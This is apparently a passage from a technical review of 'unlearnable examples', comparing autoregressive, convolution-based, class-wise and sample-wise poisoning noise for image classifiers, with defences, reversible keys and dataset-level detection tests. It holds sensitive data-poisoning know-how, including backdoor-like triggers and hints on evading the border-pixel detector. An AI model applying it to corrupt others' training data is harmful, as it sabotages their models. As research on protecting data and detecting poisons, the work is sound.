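| Noise | Form | Length 1 | Length 1, with Mixup | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | one rule per class | 11.75 | 11.40 | 14.28 |
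| 16 regions | class-wise | 15.75 | 20.81 | 47.35 |
| 4 regions | class-wise | 20.75 | 40.60 | 57.48 |
| Random | class-wise | 18.45 | 23.64 | 93.76 |
| Error-maximizing | sample-wise | 16.84 | 30.52 | 25.04 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 26.94 | 43.36 | 48.07 |

Autoregressive noise is the most effective in every column, by the widest margin when the noise is faint. At half the length, random class-wise noise has almost no effect, while autoregressive noise loses only about 2.5 points of its effect.

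But the choice of measure favours autoregressive noise. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) found in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that the largest change an autoregressive pattern makes to any value averages 0.09 of the brightness range, or about 23/255, nearly three times the usual limit of 8/255. Four-region noise that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a length of 1.72, so a length limit of 1 cuts it by about two fifths.

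When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues shrank each autoregressive pattern until its largest value was within 8/255, accuracy rose to 20.49%. Under that limit, the same network had reached only 11.45% with four-region noise in their other 2022 paper, and 16.42% with Huang and colleagues' class-wise noise. Class-wise noise is therefore stronger by the field's usual measure. But the shrunken autoregressive patterns have only about a third of their former length, so they lower accuracy a lot for their size.

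*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) tested a stricter limit of 4/255 and found that autoregressive noise transferred poorly to weaker networks. This weakness did not appear in the 2022 experiments with noise of length 1, where accuracy on six other networks, including the vision transformer, ranged from 9.24% to 19.66%. Random class-wise noise in those experiments left VGG-19 at 81.98% and EfficientNet at 86.89%.

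The noise's effect also varies unusually little with the training setup. Across nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule, accuracy averaged 12.23%, with a standard deviation of 1.22 points. For random class-wise noise, the average was 33.39% and the standard deviation was 31.24 points.

Mixup has no effect. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues explain that scaling a pattern does not change a filter's zero output, but this does not account for the second image, which Mixup adds with its own noise. The frog filter may cancel the frog noise in the blend and respond only to the rest. In a blend of 70% frog and 30% truck, its output would then be 30% of what pure truck noise would give, so the outputs would still indicate the proportions in the blended label.

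Adversarial training counteracts the noise if the trainer allows a large enough change. With adversarial noise of length 0.25, the network reached 57.08% accuracy, compared with 71.43% for 16-region noise and 84.75% for clean data. At length 0.5, it reached 81.27%, the same as on clean data.

A network also learns something from the images before it comes to rely on the rule. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' last-layer test, accuracy at the best epoch was 58.73% with autoregressive noise and 34.09% with class-wise error-minimizing noise, even though both poisons leave final accuracy near 14%.

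Finding good rules is the slowest step. The search draws eight random coefficients, divides them by their sum, and rejects the resulting rule if its values grow without limit from any of three random starting points. It also rejects the rule if an earlier class's filter responds too weakly to the noise the new rule generates, since the two classes would then be hard to tell apart. Finding rules for ten classes took about 11 hours on a single processor.

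The poisoner can reuse the same ten rules on different datasets. With them, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, 6.77% on SVHN, and 11.65% on STL-10, a ten-class dataset of 96 by 96 photographs. Sixteen-region noise reduced accuracy slightly more on SVHN, to 6.39%, but much less on STL-10, to 31.21%.

Liu and colleagues needed 15,230 seconds to generate this noise for CIFAR-10, and much of that time was probably due to how the program handles the loop. Each image requires only 3,468 weighted sums, which is little arithmetic for a modern computer, although most of them can be computed only after the previous one.

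### Convolution-based noise

*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023), short for "convolution-based unlearnable dataset", gives each class its own blur filter. For CIFAR-10, each of the ten filters has 3 by 3 weights, which makes 90 in all. In each filter, one randomly chosen weight is 1 and the other eight are random numbers between 0 and 0.3. The poisoner replaces each pixel with the weighted sum of its neighbourhood, then divides the image by its largest value to bring all values back between 0 and 1.

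The change to an image depends on its content. For example, a filter that adds 0.2 times each neighbour's value to every pixel turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 0.2, 1.2, 1.4, 1.2, and dividing by 1.4 gives 0, 0, 0.14, 0.86, 1, 0.86. Flat areas stay the same, while the two pixels beside the edge between the 0s and 1s change by 0.14, or about 36/255. The last pixel also darkens because it has no neighbour on the right.

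The change in this example is more than four times the usual noise budget, and the method sets no limit per pixel. Adversarial training defends against only small changes, so Sadasivan and colleagues wanted larger ones that would still leave the picture recognisable. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change in each image averaged 0.54, over half the brightness range. The overall size of the change (its L2 norm) averaged 6.63, compared with 1.49 for error-minimizing noise. They describe the blur as visible.

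Sadasivan and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily suspect a blurred photograph of being poisoned, because real photographs are often blurred. They concede that a whole dataset of blurred images might reveal the method. Stronger blurring makes the poison more effective, but they chose 0.3 as the upper limit for the weights partly because images made with 0.5 looked less like the originals.

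One test applied the same filter to all ten classes to check that the blur does not simply destroy the pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on those images reached 90.47% accuracy on clean images, only about four points below the usual result. With a different filter for each class, accuracy fell to 18.48%, so nearly all of the drop comes from the differences between the filters.

The method makes much larger changes than error-minimizing noise, but it is weaker in ordinary training. It is much stronger in adversarial training. The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in per cent, with adversarial noise of up to 4/255.

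| Dataset | Ordinary: error-minimizing | Ordinary: CUDA | Adversarial: error-minimizing | Adversarial: CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.20 | 18.48 | 88.62 | 44.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.60 | 12.69 | 63.43 | 34.34 |
| ImageNet subset | 1.26 | 8.96 | 63.40 | 38.68 |

When the trainer uses more adversarial noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. Mixup, Cutout and CutMix give accuracies between 25% and 27%, and greyscale conversion gives 20.12%. Sadasivan and colleagues generated the poisoned CIFAR-10 in 10.8 seconds.

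Mixing in clean data removes the effect here too. A network trained on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.30% accuracy, and adding blurred versions of the remaining images raised this to 85.61%.

The results on larger images vary widely. With the method's default settings, Kim and Sandoval-Segura measured 2.68% on the 100-class ImageNet subset, less than a third of the original figure.

Sadasivan and colleagues also analyse a simple model with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The clean data for class y is normally distributed around yμ, and its values vary independently of one another. The poisoner adds a_y times each neighbour to every value. Writing A_y for the matrix that does this, the poisoned data is distributed as

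N(y A_y μ, A_y²).

On clean data, the best boundary between the classes is the flat surface μᵀx = 0. On poisoned data it is curved:

xᵀ(A₋₁⁻² − A₁⁻²)x + bᵀx + c = 0,

where b and c depend on μ and the two filters. The first term vanishes if both classes have the same filter. Otherwise it makes use of how strongly neighbouring values vary together, which depends on the filter. Clean data has no such difference between the classes, so a classifier that relies on it makes mistakes there.

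Their theorem states that for any filter on one class, the poisoner can find a filter for the other that lowers clean accuracy. This guarantees some loss but not a large one, because any boundary other than the best one does worse on clean data. In the model, the method resembles autoregressive noise because both reveal the label through the relation between neighbouring values, which a weighted sum of single pixels captures poorly.

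### A detector and a defence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* that images blurred this way tend to be dark along their borders. This is probably because the filter treats everything outside the picture as black, as in the six-pixel example.

Li and colleagues' detector adds up the pixel values along each of the four borders, separately for red, green and blue. A linear support vector machine then uses these twelve sums to decide whether a convolution produced the image. They tested the detector on mixtures of six poisons in equal parts. Three of the poisons were convolution-based, namely CUDA and two new variants with purely horizontal or purely vertical filters. The detector classified 87.63% to 90.94% of the images correctly in four CIFAR-10 mixtures, and about 99.9% in three mixtures from a 20-class ImageNet subset.

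All the images in these mixtures contained some poison, so the results show that the detector can tell convolution-based poisons from others, but not how often it would wrongly flag clean photographs. The detector also depends on a side effect that a poisoner could probably avoid, for instance by blurring a slightly larger picture and cropping off the border. The general detection test by Zhu, Yu and Gao does not help here, since according to Li and colleagues it cannot identify convolution-based poisons.

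Their defence, COIN, corrupts the images further so that the class filters no longer stand out. For every pixel, the trainer draws a random horizontal and vertical shift, each between −2 and 2 pixels, and reads the new value from the shifted position. If that position falls between pixels, the new value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. For example, a shift of 1.3 pixels to the right with no vertical shift gives 70% of the value one pixel to the right plus 30% of the value two pixels to the right. Positions beyond the border wrap round to the opposite side.

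Each image in a class then has a different random distortion on top of the shared filter. In experiments on a two-class model like the one above, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rises when the distortions become less alike within a class or more alike across classes.

The table gives average clean test accuracy over four networks in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | COIN |
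|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.92 | 47.04 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.42 | 33.85 | 47.41 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 22.60 | 36.60 | 37.48 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 37.5 | 52.5 | 60.9 |

On CIFAR-10, COIN recovers most of the lost accuracy. It does about as well against the horizontal and vertical variants, with average accuracies of 73.05% and 72.44%. On ImageNet, it is less than a percentage point better than adversarial training, perhaps because a two-pixel shift matters less in an image 224 pixels wide than in one 32 pixels wide. Each figure for a single network comes from one run, so such a small gap is weak evidence that COIN is better.

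Random distortion does not always restore accuracy. Sadasivan and colleagues blurred each training batch with additional random filters, but accuracy stayed at 13.37% or lower. If all images in a batch received the same extra blur, the differences between the class filters would have remained. COIN varies the distortion from image to image and even from pixel to pixel.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura reached slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 by trying to undo the blur. They sharpened each image with a slightly randomised filter and kept only the lowest 30% of its frequencies, which brought ResNet-18 to 78.53%. Sharpening alone gave 29.01%, and frequency filtering alone gave at most 37.48%. They randomised the filter to break the link between filter and label, but a fixed sharpening filter followed by the same frequency cut already gave 72.60%, so most of the recovery comes from combining the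 two steps.

### What the network learns

Networks trained on either poison learn the rule itself. Kim and Sandoval-Segura added new autoregressive noise to the CIFAR-10 test images. A poisoned ResNet-18 classified 100% of the images correctly when the noise followed the rule of the image's own class, and none when it followed the next class's rule. Sadasivan and colleagues did the same with blur filters and measured accuracies of 99.91% and 2.53%.

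The network could not have memorised these patterns, because each autoregressive pattern had a new random start and each blur acted on a photograph that was not in the training set. Fixed class-wise noise produces the same behaviour, with 99.99% and 0.25% for four regions. The network can learn either a fixed pattern or a relation between neighbouring pixels, as long as it predicts the label reliably.

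The labels "class-wise" and "sample-wise" are a poor fit for methods that use one rule per class to generate a different pattern for every image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues count autoregressive noise as sample-wise, while Kim and Sandoval-Segura describe it as applied "in a class-wise manner". Both descriptions are accurate, because the patterns differ between images even when the rule is the same.

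The difference matters if an original image leaks. Comparing a blurred CIFAR-10 picture with its original gives about a thousand equations per colour channel for nine filter weights, so one leak should reveal the filter for the entire class. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that leaked originals would defeat the method, and assume that the publisher deletes them. A leaked original should also let a trainer estimate the coefficients of an autoregressive rule, but the trainer could not directly subtract the noise from the other frog pictures, because each has its own unknown random start.

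## Reusing a class pattern on new images

Someone who regularly posts photographs also has to protect future ones. With class-wise noise, they can store a single pattern and add it to each new photograph, which takes one addition per pixel value. A class-conditional rule, such as a blur filter, is just as easy to reuse.

Optimized sample-wise noise is harder to extend to new images. In Huang and colleagues' algorithm, each image's pattern builds up over several rounds while the source model changes. The poisoner could save the final model and run the usual 20 gradient steps on a new photograph, but the new pattern would lack the updates from earlier rounds and might not fit well with the others. Rerunning the whole algorithm would also produce new patterns for the old photographs, which are already online.

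A trained generator network avoids this problem. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, describe one that turns an image x into

x′ = x + ε · tanh(g(x)),

where g is the generator and ε the noise budget. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no value changes by more than ε. During training, the generator and a set of source models, one for each computer vision task, take turns lowering the same loss. Qu and colleagues also check each trial update of the generator on tasks that did not contribute to it, so that the noise works for more than one purpose. Once training is over, a new photograph needs only one pass through the generator. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) uses the same kind of network.

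Huang and colleagues' experiments show that their class patterns can be reused on new images without another optimization. Qu and colleagues list the method among those that typically need a new optimization for every new set of images, which is a fair description of its sample-wise form.

### Patterns made from other images

The simplest evidence that class patterns work on new images, at least from the same dataset, comes from Huang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiment. Patterns made from a fifth of the training images held ResNet-18 to 16.42% accuracy when added to all of them. If the patterns had worked only on the images used to make them, the other 40,000 would have served as clean training data. Accuracy should then have been close to 94.24%, the figure Huang and colleagues measured with a fifth of the images poisoned and the rest clean.

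In a harder test, the researchers made the patterns on a different dataset. They shrank all the ImageNet images to 32 by 32 pixels, computed class-wise noise on them, and matched each CIFAR-10 class with an ImageNet class that looked similar. Most of the matches are narrower versions of the CIFAR-10 class, such as airliner for airplane and golden retriever for dog. Others are looser, such as zebra for horse and ox for deer. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 all finished at around 10% accuracy.

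The three networks learned some useful features in the first epoch, more than they did with noise made on CIFAR-10 itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that noise fitted to narrow classes is less effective on broad ones.

Matching patterns to similar classes may matter less than it seems. Random class-wise noise isn't derived from any image, yet it also reduces ResNet-18 to about 10% test accuracy. So the pattern used on horses probably didn't need to come from zebra pictures, and any ten patterns might work if they differ enough from each other and the network learns them easily. Shuffling which pattern goes with which class would test this.

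Still, optimized patterns may preserve something that random patterns lack. DenseNet-121 reached over 80% accuracy on images with random class noise in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but learned almost nothing useful from images with the ImageNet patterns. The two groups used different training recipes, which could explain some of the difference.

Huang and colleagues also added ImageNet patterns to only four CIFAR-10 classes: airplane, car, ship and truck. The network failed on clean pictures from those four classes, but its performance on the other six did not drop. A poisoner can therefore reuse patterns for just the classes that need protection.

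Huang and colleagues' transfer test for sample-wise noise is not directly comparable. They computed noise for the ship pictures in CIFAR-10, then added the poisoned ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. Early in training, the network recognised about 60% of clean ship pictures, but by the end it could no longer recognise them. They suspect the early success came from features ships share with other classes in CIFAR-100.

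The ship test kept every pattern on its own image and changed only the rest of the training set. The result is encouraging for someone whose photographs end up in a large scraped collection, because they don't need to know what else it contains. But the test does not show that a sample-wise pattern works on a new photograph. A trainer who stopped at the right epoch could also have kept much of the early accuracy on ships.

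Later papers describe transfer as more limited. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* that most methods produce noise that is strongly tied to a particular training set and becomes much less effective on unseen data or tasks. The survey by Li and colleagues makes the same point. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *One for All* that existing noise also depends on the trainer using the expected labels or on the data coming from a particular dataset.

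Huang and colleagues' ImageNet result does not necessarily conflict with this. Their conditions favoured transfer, because they covered every image of CIFAR-10 with a complete set of fixed patterns and knew which ten classes the trainer would use. The remedy in the *Versatile Transferable* paper also suggests class patterns have an advantage here. It trains a generator to align its noise with the class labels, so the noise depends less on what the image shows. This should make the noise for images of the same class more alike, and so closer to a class pattern.

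### Tests on face photographs

Protecting selfies is one of the main uses Huang and colleagues had in mind. They tested it on WebFace, which contains face photographs of 10,575 people, with each person as a class. They poisoned the training photographs of 50 people and left the rest clean. They generated the noise using a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 different people from another dataset, CelebA. A user would therefore need a small collection of faces, but no access to the rest of the trainer's data.

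They then trained an Inception-ResNet, a larger convolutional network, on the mixture. It correctly identified 16% of the clean test photographs of the 50 protected people, compared with 86% for everyone else.

Huang and colleagues do not say which form of noise they used, so it is unclear whether this test supports reusing class patterns. If they computed the patterns on the CelebA faces and added them to the WebFace ones, the noise must have been class-wise, and the test would be strong evidence for reuse. But they could instead have trained the source model on the CelebA faces and then computed a separate pattern for each WebFace photograph. In that case, the test would show that a user can make effective noise with a model trained on strangers' faces, but not that a stored pattern works on new pictures.

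Yu and colleagues ran a clearer version of the test on the same dataset. They again poisoned the photographs of 50 people, and drew the noise around class centres. The network identified 13.6% of those people's clean photographs and over 80% of everyone else's. Yu and colleagues point out that the user needs no extra face data. A user who stored their class centre and mixing matrix could draw noise for a new photograph at any time.

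Both tests measure how well a network picks a person from a fixed list. Face verification instead compares a network's internal features for two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, who need not have been in the training data. When Huang and colleagues used their partly poisoned network this way, it still performed well on the 50 protected people, though less well than on the others. Training on the clean photographs of 10,525 people had given it features that work for faces in general.

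Verification failed only when the whole dataset was poisoned. On a standard set of 6,000 face pairs, the area under the ROC curve then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 1 is perfect verification and 0.5 is guessing. A person who adds a stored pattern to their own photographs can therefore keep a network from learning them as a class, but a system that compares features would probably still recognise the person.

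### What the network follows

A stored pattern works on a new image only if the network associates it with the class, whatever the image shows. ResNet-18 did this for both forms of error-minimizing noise when Zhu and colleagues moved the noise to images of another class. It predicted the noise's class for 100% of the images with class-wise noise and 99.91% with sample-wise noise, and the image's real class for 0.00% in both cases.

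The network also recognised 100% of the class-wise noise and 99.98% of the sample-wise noise when shown the noise without a picture. A difference between the two forms appeared only when Zhu and colleagues added random changes four times as large as the noise budget. The network still identified at least 99.20% of the class-wise patterns, but between 84.84% and 89.38% of the sample-wise ones, depending on how the team drew the changes.

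Sample-wise error-minimizing noise is thus less tied to its image than the name suggests. A poisoner might be able to reuse the pattern from an old frog picture on a new one. But Zhu and colleagues tested networks that had already learned the noise on the images it was made for, and a network might not learn it as well from mismatched images. Other sample-wise noise can depend more on its image, as Liu and colleagues found for robust error-minimizing noise.

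This behaviour resembles a backdoor, since anyone who knows the frog pattern can make the network label a truck as a frog. Huang and colleagues tested how well class-wise noise works as a backdoor trigger when only part of the training data carries it. They trained six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with between 0% and 100% of the images poisoned. They then took clean test images, added the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to each, and counted how often the network predicted that class.

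With error-maximizing noise, the trigger worked in more than 75% of cases when only 20% of the training images were poisoned. Random and error-minimizing noise needed at least 80% poisoned to reach a similar rate. Huang and colleagues think this may be because error-maximizing noise makes an image hard to classify, so the network learns more from it and memorizes the noise better.

Zhu and colleagues' figures come from fully poisoned training sets, so the two experiments are consistent. When many images in each class are clean, the network has to learn what frogs and trucks look like, and error-minimizing patterns have less influence on its predictions.

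The share of poisoned images within each class probably matters more than the share in the whole dataset. In the face tests, the protected people made up less than 0.5% of the classes, but every training photograph of them carried noise. If someone has already posted hundreds of unprotected photographs and a trainer collects those as well, they serve as clean examples of that person, and adding a pattern to new photographs will not achieve much.

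### Class patterns as a key

Class patterns can also make poisoning reversible. A photographer might want to publish poisoned pictures but let paying customers train on the originals. With class-wise noise, each customer needs only the labels and one pattern per class to recover them, instead of one pattern per picture.

Peng and Chen (2022), in *Learnability Lock*, wanted a small key of this kind without adding identical noise to every image of a class. Their simpler version scales and shifts each pixel value:

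x′ = w_y · x + b_y.

Each class y has its own w and b for every position and colour. To stay within the budget ε, w lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2, and b between −ε/2 and ε/2. The customer recovers the image by computing

x = (x′ − b_y) / w_y,

apart from small losses where a value would have gone beyond black or white.

The change depends on the image. With a budget of 8/255 and the largest allowed w and b, a dark pixel value of 0.2 rises by 4.8/255 and a bright one of 0.8 by 7.2/255. Peng and Chen argue that this variation makes the noise harder to detect and reverse-engineer than a fixed pattern, although leaked original images could still help a trainer work out w and b. For CIFAR-10, the key has 61,440 numbers, twice as many as ordinary class-wise noise.

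They find w and b with much the same alternating procedure that Huang and colleagues use for error-minimizing noise. A second version replaces the scaling and shifting with a small convolutional network for each class. To undo the noise, the customer estimates it from the current version of the image, subtracts that estimate from the published image, and repeats. This version's key can be smaller because its size does not have to grow with the image.

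*Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) instead uses ordinary class-wise noise, but derives it from per-image noise. In each round, the poisoner trains a source model on the protected images and then computes noise for every image that makes the model's prediction as certain as possible. Averaging this noise within each class gives

η_c = (1/n_c) · Σ ηᵢ,

where the sum runs over the n_c images of class c. The poisoner sends customers only these averages, and they subtract the right one from each image.

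Storing one averaged pattern per class takes much less space than storing a separate pattern for each image. For 100 classes of 256-by-256-pixel images, the averaged patterns take up about 20 megabytes at one byte per value. Separate patterns for roughly 129,000 training images would take up about 25 gigabytes.

Averaging could easily have weakened the noise. Huang and colleagues' sample-wise patterns, for example, would keep only about 35% of their amplitude if averaged. The 2026 method averages in every round, so the source model always trains on the patterns that the poisoner will publish, and later rounds can build on what the images share.

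The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in per cent for both schemes. The averaged noise has a budget of 4/255, half the usual one.

| Scheme | Dataset | Clean data | Protected data | After using the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift | CIFAR-10 | 91.60 | 12.38 | 90.66 |
| Scale and shift | CIFAR-100 | 68.46 | 8.58 | 67.16 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 91.02 | 16.60 | 91.95 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 69.27 | 8.92 | 68.93 |
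| Averaged noise | CIFAR-10 | 94.49 | 10.50 | 94.43 |
| Averaged noise | ImageNet, 100 classes | 71.39 | 8.96 | 69.72 |

Both schemes block ordinary training, and the key restores nearly all the lost accuracy. Peng and Chen's transformations are also more effective against adversarial training than Huang and colleagues' error-minimizing noise. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 65.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with scaling and shifting and 71.78% with the convolutional version, compared with 85.89% with error-minimizing noise.

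A leaked key is the obvious danger. Peng and Chen made two locks for CIFAR-10 and tried to open one with the other's key. Accuracy stayed between 11.35% and 19.83% in all four combinations of the two versions. A publisher could therefore limit the damage from a leak by giving each customer a differently locked copy. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* addresses the case where someone removes the noise and passes on the clean pictures. It puts a hidden watermark in each image before adding the noise. The watermark remains after the noise is removed and lets the owner prove where the pictures came from, but it cannot stop anyone from training on them.

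The same key should also work for pictures the photographer takes later, because the transformation or pattern is the same for the whole class. Huang and colleagues succeeded with patterns made from a fifth of CIFAR-10, which supports this, at least for new pictures that resemble the old ones.

### When the trainer chooses other classes

All these uses of a class pattern assume that the poisoner can guess how the trainer will label the images. A pattern on all of one person's photographs is a poor shortcut if the trainer labels them by location. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tests such a mismatch by making noise for labels predicted by an ImageNet model, then training on the dataset's real labels. On Pets, which contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs, ResNet-18 still reached 52.96% accuracy with error-minimizing noise, compared with 62.31% on clean data. The paper proposes cluster-wise noise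 instead, which needs no labels. A pretrained network extracts features from each image, K-means clustering sorts the images into ten groups with similar features, and all images in a group get the same pattern. The poisoner optimizes each pattern to move its group's features towards the centre of a different group. When the features came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, accuracy on Pets fell to 4.69%. Accuracy also stayed close to chance when the trainer merged the breeds into as few as five classes. However, the noise limit was 16/255, and the method was weaker on the 100-class ImageNet subset, where accuracy was 39.78%, compared with 77.76% on clean data. A poisoner could presumably reuse these patterns too, by giving each new photograph the pattern of the group with the nearest centre.

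## Detecting poisoned data with simple networks

People who call class-wise noise easy to detect may mean that it is easy to notice that a dataset is poisoned, to pick out the poisoned images, or to recover the noise pattern. Using a fixed pattern for each class makes recovery easier. Averaging the images of a class can reveal its pattern, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the weights of a linear model trained on the data resemble the patterns. But a trainer who only wants to know whether a dataset is safe to use does not need to recover the pattern.

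Accuracy alone does not reliably reveal poisoning. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues measured at least 99.98% accuracy on validation images set aside from the poisoned data, for five kinds of noise. That is suspiciously high, since the same network reaches only about 95% on clean CIFAR-10. When part of the training data is clean, however, even accuracy on a clean test set may look normal. Liu and colleagues reached 88.56% accuracy by training on a clean 40% of CIFAR-10, and adding the other 60% in poisoned form made almost no difference.

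Few methods detect the poison directly. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues listed four in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*: linear separability, iterative filtering, dataset watermarking, and the border-pixel detector for convolution-based noise. The 2023 paper is still the main source of side-by-side results for class-wise and sample-wise noise generated by the same algorithm.

### Two tests for a whole dataset

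The first test in that paper relies on simple networks being bad at classifying photographs but good at classifying most poisoning noise.

1. Train a linear classifier on the suspect images and their labels. Alternatively, use a two-layer network whose hidden layer has as many units as an image has values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.
2. Measure how many of these same training images it labels correctly.
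3. If the figure is above 70%, treat the dataset as poisoned.

The second test uses a deep network and a large change in brightness.

1. Split the suspect data at random into a training set and a validation set.
2. Add the same constant to every pixel value in the training set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the constant is 0.5 or −0.5, about sixteen times the usual noise budget.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, without data augmentation.
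4. Measure its accuracy on the unshifted validation set, and treat the dataset as poisoned if the figure is above 70%.

Zhu and colleagues say the shift destroys the original features of the images. They note that a shift of 1 would leave every image blank, so they presumably cut off values outside the normal range. With a shift of 0.5, everything brighter than mid-grey then becomes white, and a network trained on such washed-out images does badly on ordinary ones. The noise consists largely of small differences between pixels. These survive wherever the image has not turned fully white or black, so the network can still learn them and recognise them in the unshifted images.

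The table gives the percentage accuracy in each test on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. "Darker" and "brighter" are the two versions of the shift test.

| Noise | Form | Linear | Two-layer | Darker | Brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | 46.53 | 57.33 | 49.08 | 42.12 |
| Random | class-wise | 100.0 | 99.13 | 100.0 | 99.84 |
| 4 regions | class-wise | 97.15 | 99.82 | 98.74 | 99.84 |
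| One pixel | class-wise | 99.94 | 99.78 | 98.66 | 85.13 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 100.0 | 99.66 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 99.99 | 99.77 | 97.85 | 100.0 |
| NTGA | sample-wise | 97.39 | 99.13 | 90.82 | 95.26 |
| Error-maximizing | sample-wise | 80.48 | 98.52 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 78.49 | 99.41 | 99.10 | 99.40 |
| Autoregressive | one rule per class | 46.96 | 96.75 | 90.96 | 99.98 |
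| Convolution-based | one rule per class | 97.89 | 80.40 | 13.62 | 25.08 |

A linear classifier fits 99.99% of the images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 100% of those with class-wise noise, so the usual claim is wrong for this type of noise. The sample-wise patterns within a class have enough in common for a linear classifier to use, even when the noise is very faint. With a budget of only 1/255, the classifier fitted 76.63% of the images with sample-wise noise, so the test would still flag them. At that budget, the test would narrowly miss class-wise noise made of 16 regions.

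The claim is partly true for other kinds of noise. The linear test flagged every fixed class pattern in the table by a wide margin, but error-maximizing and robust error-minimizing noise came much closer to the threshold. (Another table in the same paper gives 82.48% for error-maximizing noise instead of 80.48%.) On CIFAR-100, the linear test missed both, at 37.41% and 40.25%, compared with 31.71% for clean data. The source model also affected the results. When Zhu and colleagues computed error-minimizing noise on a VGG-16 instead of a ResNet-18, the linear test result fell to 89.43% for sample-wise noise and stayed at 100% for class-wise noise.

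*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) repeats the linear test with logistic regression and reports similar figures for CIFAR-10: 48.04% for clean images, 99.98% for error-minimizing noise, 76.12% for error-maximizing noise and 77.82% for robust error-minimizing noise. The paper does not give separate results for the two forms of error-minimizing noise.

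The two-layer network removes most of the difference between class-wise and sample-wise noise, fitting at least 96.75% of the images for every kind of noise in the table except the convolution-based one. It probably succeeds with autoregressive noise because two hidden units with opposite weights can together give the same response to a pattern and its negative, which a linear classifier cannot do. Zhu and colleagues stopped at two layers because a three-layer network also fits clean photographs too well.

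Conversely, both simple networks detect convolution-based noise, but the shift test misses it. Li and colleagues' statement that Zhu, Yu and Gao's method cannot identify convolution-based poisons is therefore too broad, at least for whole datasets. The linear classifier may be using the dark borders that Li and colleagues noticed, since the darkness of each border depends on the class's filter. The shift test's accuracies of 13.62% and 25.08% are far below those for clean data, so the test could be more useful if unusually low results were also treated as a possible warning.

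Both simple networks missed one poison that Zhu and colleagues tested, which was designed for training without labels. The linear classifier fitted 47.49% of the poisoned images and the two-layer network 56.87%, but the shift test flagged them at 81.31% and 78.28%. A trainer who ran both the two-layer test and the darker shift test, and treated a positive result from either as evidence of poisoning, would have detected all 18 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 in the paper.

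### Partly poisoned datasets

Each test produces one result for a whole dataset, so clean images weaken the signal from poisoned ones. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect for the darker shift test. The table shows accuracy in per cent for different shares of poisoned images. Accuracy for clean data is 49.08%.

| Noise | Form | 80% poisoned | 60% | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | class-wise | 86.24 | 77.53 | 65.92 | 53.07 |
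| 16 regions | class-wise | 87.15 | 78.77 | 70.53 | 57.90 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 85.38 | 75.18 | 62.07 | 53.44 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 85.06 | 73.66 | 71.59 | 70.73 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 86.71 | 73.06 | 60.92 | 51.52 |

The test flags all five kinds of noise when at least 60% of the images are poisoned. Its accuracy threshold of 70% limits how small a share it can detect. Even if the network labelled every poisoned image correctly and did as well on the others as it does on clean data, its accuracy would pass 70% only once about 41% of the images were poisoned.

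When a fifth of the data is poisoned with error-minimizing noise, the test detects the sample-wise form, with a validation accuracy of 70.73%, but misses the class-wise form, with 53.44%. This is the reverse of the usual claim. However, the noise cannot explain all of the sample-wise accuracy. Labelling every poisoned validation image correctly would contribute only 20 points, so at least 50.73 points must come from the clean images. The network must therefore have labelled at least 63% of the clean images correctly, compared with 49% in the run on entirely clean data.

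Variation between training runs could explain the result, and the paper does not report the spread over repeated runs. Robust error-minimizing noise is also sample-wise, and it has the lowest figure in the 20% column. The result is therefore weak evidence that sample-wise noise in general is easier to notice, though it does not support the opposite claim.

Such a test is unlikely to detect the poisoning if someone protects only their own photographs, because one person's pictures are too few to noticeably change the accuracy on a large dataset.

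### The threshold and false alarms

Zhu and colleagues report results for 30 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. With the threshold at 70%, the linear test missed six, the brighter shift test missed two, and the two-layer test and the darker shift test missed one each. None of the tests flagged any of the clean versions as poisoned.

Three clean datasets are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur in practice, and the right threshold depends on the data. With a threshold of 50%, the two-layer test would wrongly flag clean CIFAR-10. Some clean datasets are easy to classify. A linear classifier correctly labels roughly nine in ten images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so the test would wrongly flag it as poisoned.

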